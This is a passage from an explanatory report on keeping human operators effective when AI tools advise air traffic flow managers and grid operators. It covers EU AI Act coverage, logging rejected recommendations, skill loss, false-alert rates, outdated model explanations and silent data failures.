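For air traffic, the Act instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation. When the European Commission writes detailed rules on safety-related AI, including for air traffic management, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. European controllers will therefore get these protections only through future aviation rules.

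The duties may not apply even in a grid control room. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A system that disconnects a dangerously overloaded line might well qualify. A tool that suggests switching plans a day ahead, as GridOptions does, less clearly qualifies, because an operator reviews each plan and other equipment protects the lines. The Act also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

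The duties are not yet in force either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including power supply and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

### Recording what was on the screen

Running the software again later may not reproduce what the manager saw. The log should therefore record the recommendation, any reasons shown, the age of the data, the software version, and who accepted or rejected the recommendation and when. When a recommendation passes through several offices, as with SMART, each office should record what it received.

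Rejected recommendations are especially worth logging because they help test the forecast. If a manager reroutes flights and no overload follows, nobody can tell whether the measure worked or the forecast was wrong. If the manager rejects the measure, the traffic that follows shows whether the predicted overload occurs. The test is imperfect, because managers will tend to reject the advice that looks worst, but it takes very little extra effort.

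Logs also don't record everything staff notice. In *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), 24 House Democrats cite reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who questioned the pace of deployment. They also write that they have received no substantive proof that the FAA properly validated the system before expanding it, and ask what would keep operations going if the software failed. The reports of retaliation may be wrong, but if staff believe them, the agency will hear about faults later than it should, and the faults described below develop slowly enough for people to get used to them.

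### Losing the skill to take over

The best evidence on whether years of monitoring erode skills, as the TAPAS controllers feared, comes from other jobs. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, controllers would probably lose the ability to plan a sequence of instructions sooner than the ability to give one.

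Hospital evidence suggests that this loss of skill can happen quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. When working without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

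An early sign that managers are losing skill would be that they wait for a recommendation before looking at the demand chart. A stronger sign is that they perform worse without the tool, for example by taking longer than last year to produce a workable plan for the same kind of hotspot. The obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool, either in a simulator or on quiet shifts, when managers can decide first and look at the advice afterwards. It is unclear how much practice is enough.

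Practice should concentrate on what people would have to do if the tool stopped. For a flow manager, that might mean capping the number of flights into a sector and deciding when to open another. Some skills are not worth maintaining. CASA has long calculated individual delays for flow managers, and nobody proposes to retrain them to do it by hand.

### Too many alerts

Overloads are uncommon, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it checks 1,000 combinations of sector and hour each day, of which 10 will be overloaded. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags 3% of the others, staff will see about 39 alerts, and fewer than a quarter will be real. A stricter threshold that catches eight and wrongly flags 1% would produce about 18 alerts, nearly half of them real. It would also miss one more overload a day, and the people who handle the overloads should help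 decide whether that is acceptable.

False alerts do not always make people stop responding. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed about 500 conflict alerts from five US centres. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones or respond late. They could see the aircraft for themselves and had often begun to act before the alert sounded, so it was mostly a backup. A manager warned about tomorrow's traffic has less to check the warning against, and a controller who has come to rely on software for detection would also be less able to check an alert.

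The number of alerts is a poor sign of fatigue. It is more useful to track how quickly operators respond to real alerts, and what share of all alerts they dismiss within a second or two without opening the details. If one type of alert almost never leads to action, the designers should change its threshold, combine it with others or move it to a list that operators check when they have time.

### Explanations that describe an older model

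Developers retrain models as traffic changes, which can make an explanation wrong without any visible fault. If the TAPAS team had retrained its network but kept the old decision trees, the trees would still have produced clear explanations, but of the old network's behaviour. Training slides, help pages and an instructor's advice that the model usually chooses turns can become outdated in the same way.

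A software update can cause problems even when it improves accuracy. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested people on a simplified decision task and found that a better model could make the team perform worse if it failed in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. Suppose the old version is right in 90 of 100 test cases and the new one in 94, but the new one gets four cases wrong that the old one got right. Four of the new version's six errors are then in cases that users have learned not to check.

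The warning signs are falling fidelity on recent decisions, measured separately for each type of decision, and operators saying that the tool "has started doing" something. The remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases, then release the model, its explanations and the training notes together under one version number. Staff then need a short briefing on the cases where the advice has changed.

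### When a quiet screen means a fault

The controller noticed every failure in the TAPAS malfunction tests, but those runs were short. In routine operation, a failure can go unnoticed, as one did before the North American blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working early in the afternoon of the blackout without alerting the operators. For more than an hour, they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing serious was wrong, while power lines failed. The company's computer staff knew that servers had crashed but did not tell the control room that the alarms might be affected.

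Losing a few of SMART's 200 data streams would be harder to notice than a complete crash. Duffy said radar data had become inconsistent during the November ground stop. If a planning tool kept using the last good values from a source like that, its map could look normal for some time. Lawmakers had already asked how SMART performs with degraded data, but the FAA has not published an answer.

Signs of this kind of failure include a forecast that stays unchanged for longer than usual and staff finding faults before the software reports them. The display should show when each important data source last updated, and change clearly when the data is too old to use. A separate program should check that the tool is still running, because software that has stopped cannot report its own failure. Engineers can test both by cutting off a data source in a copy of the system during training and timing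 how long someone in the room takes to notice.
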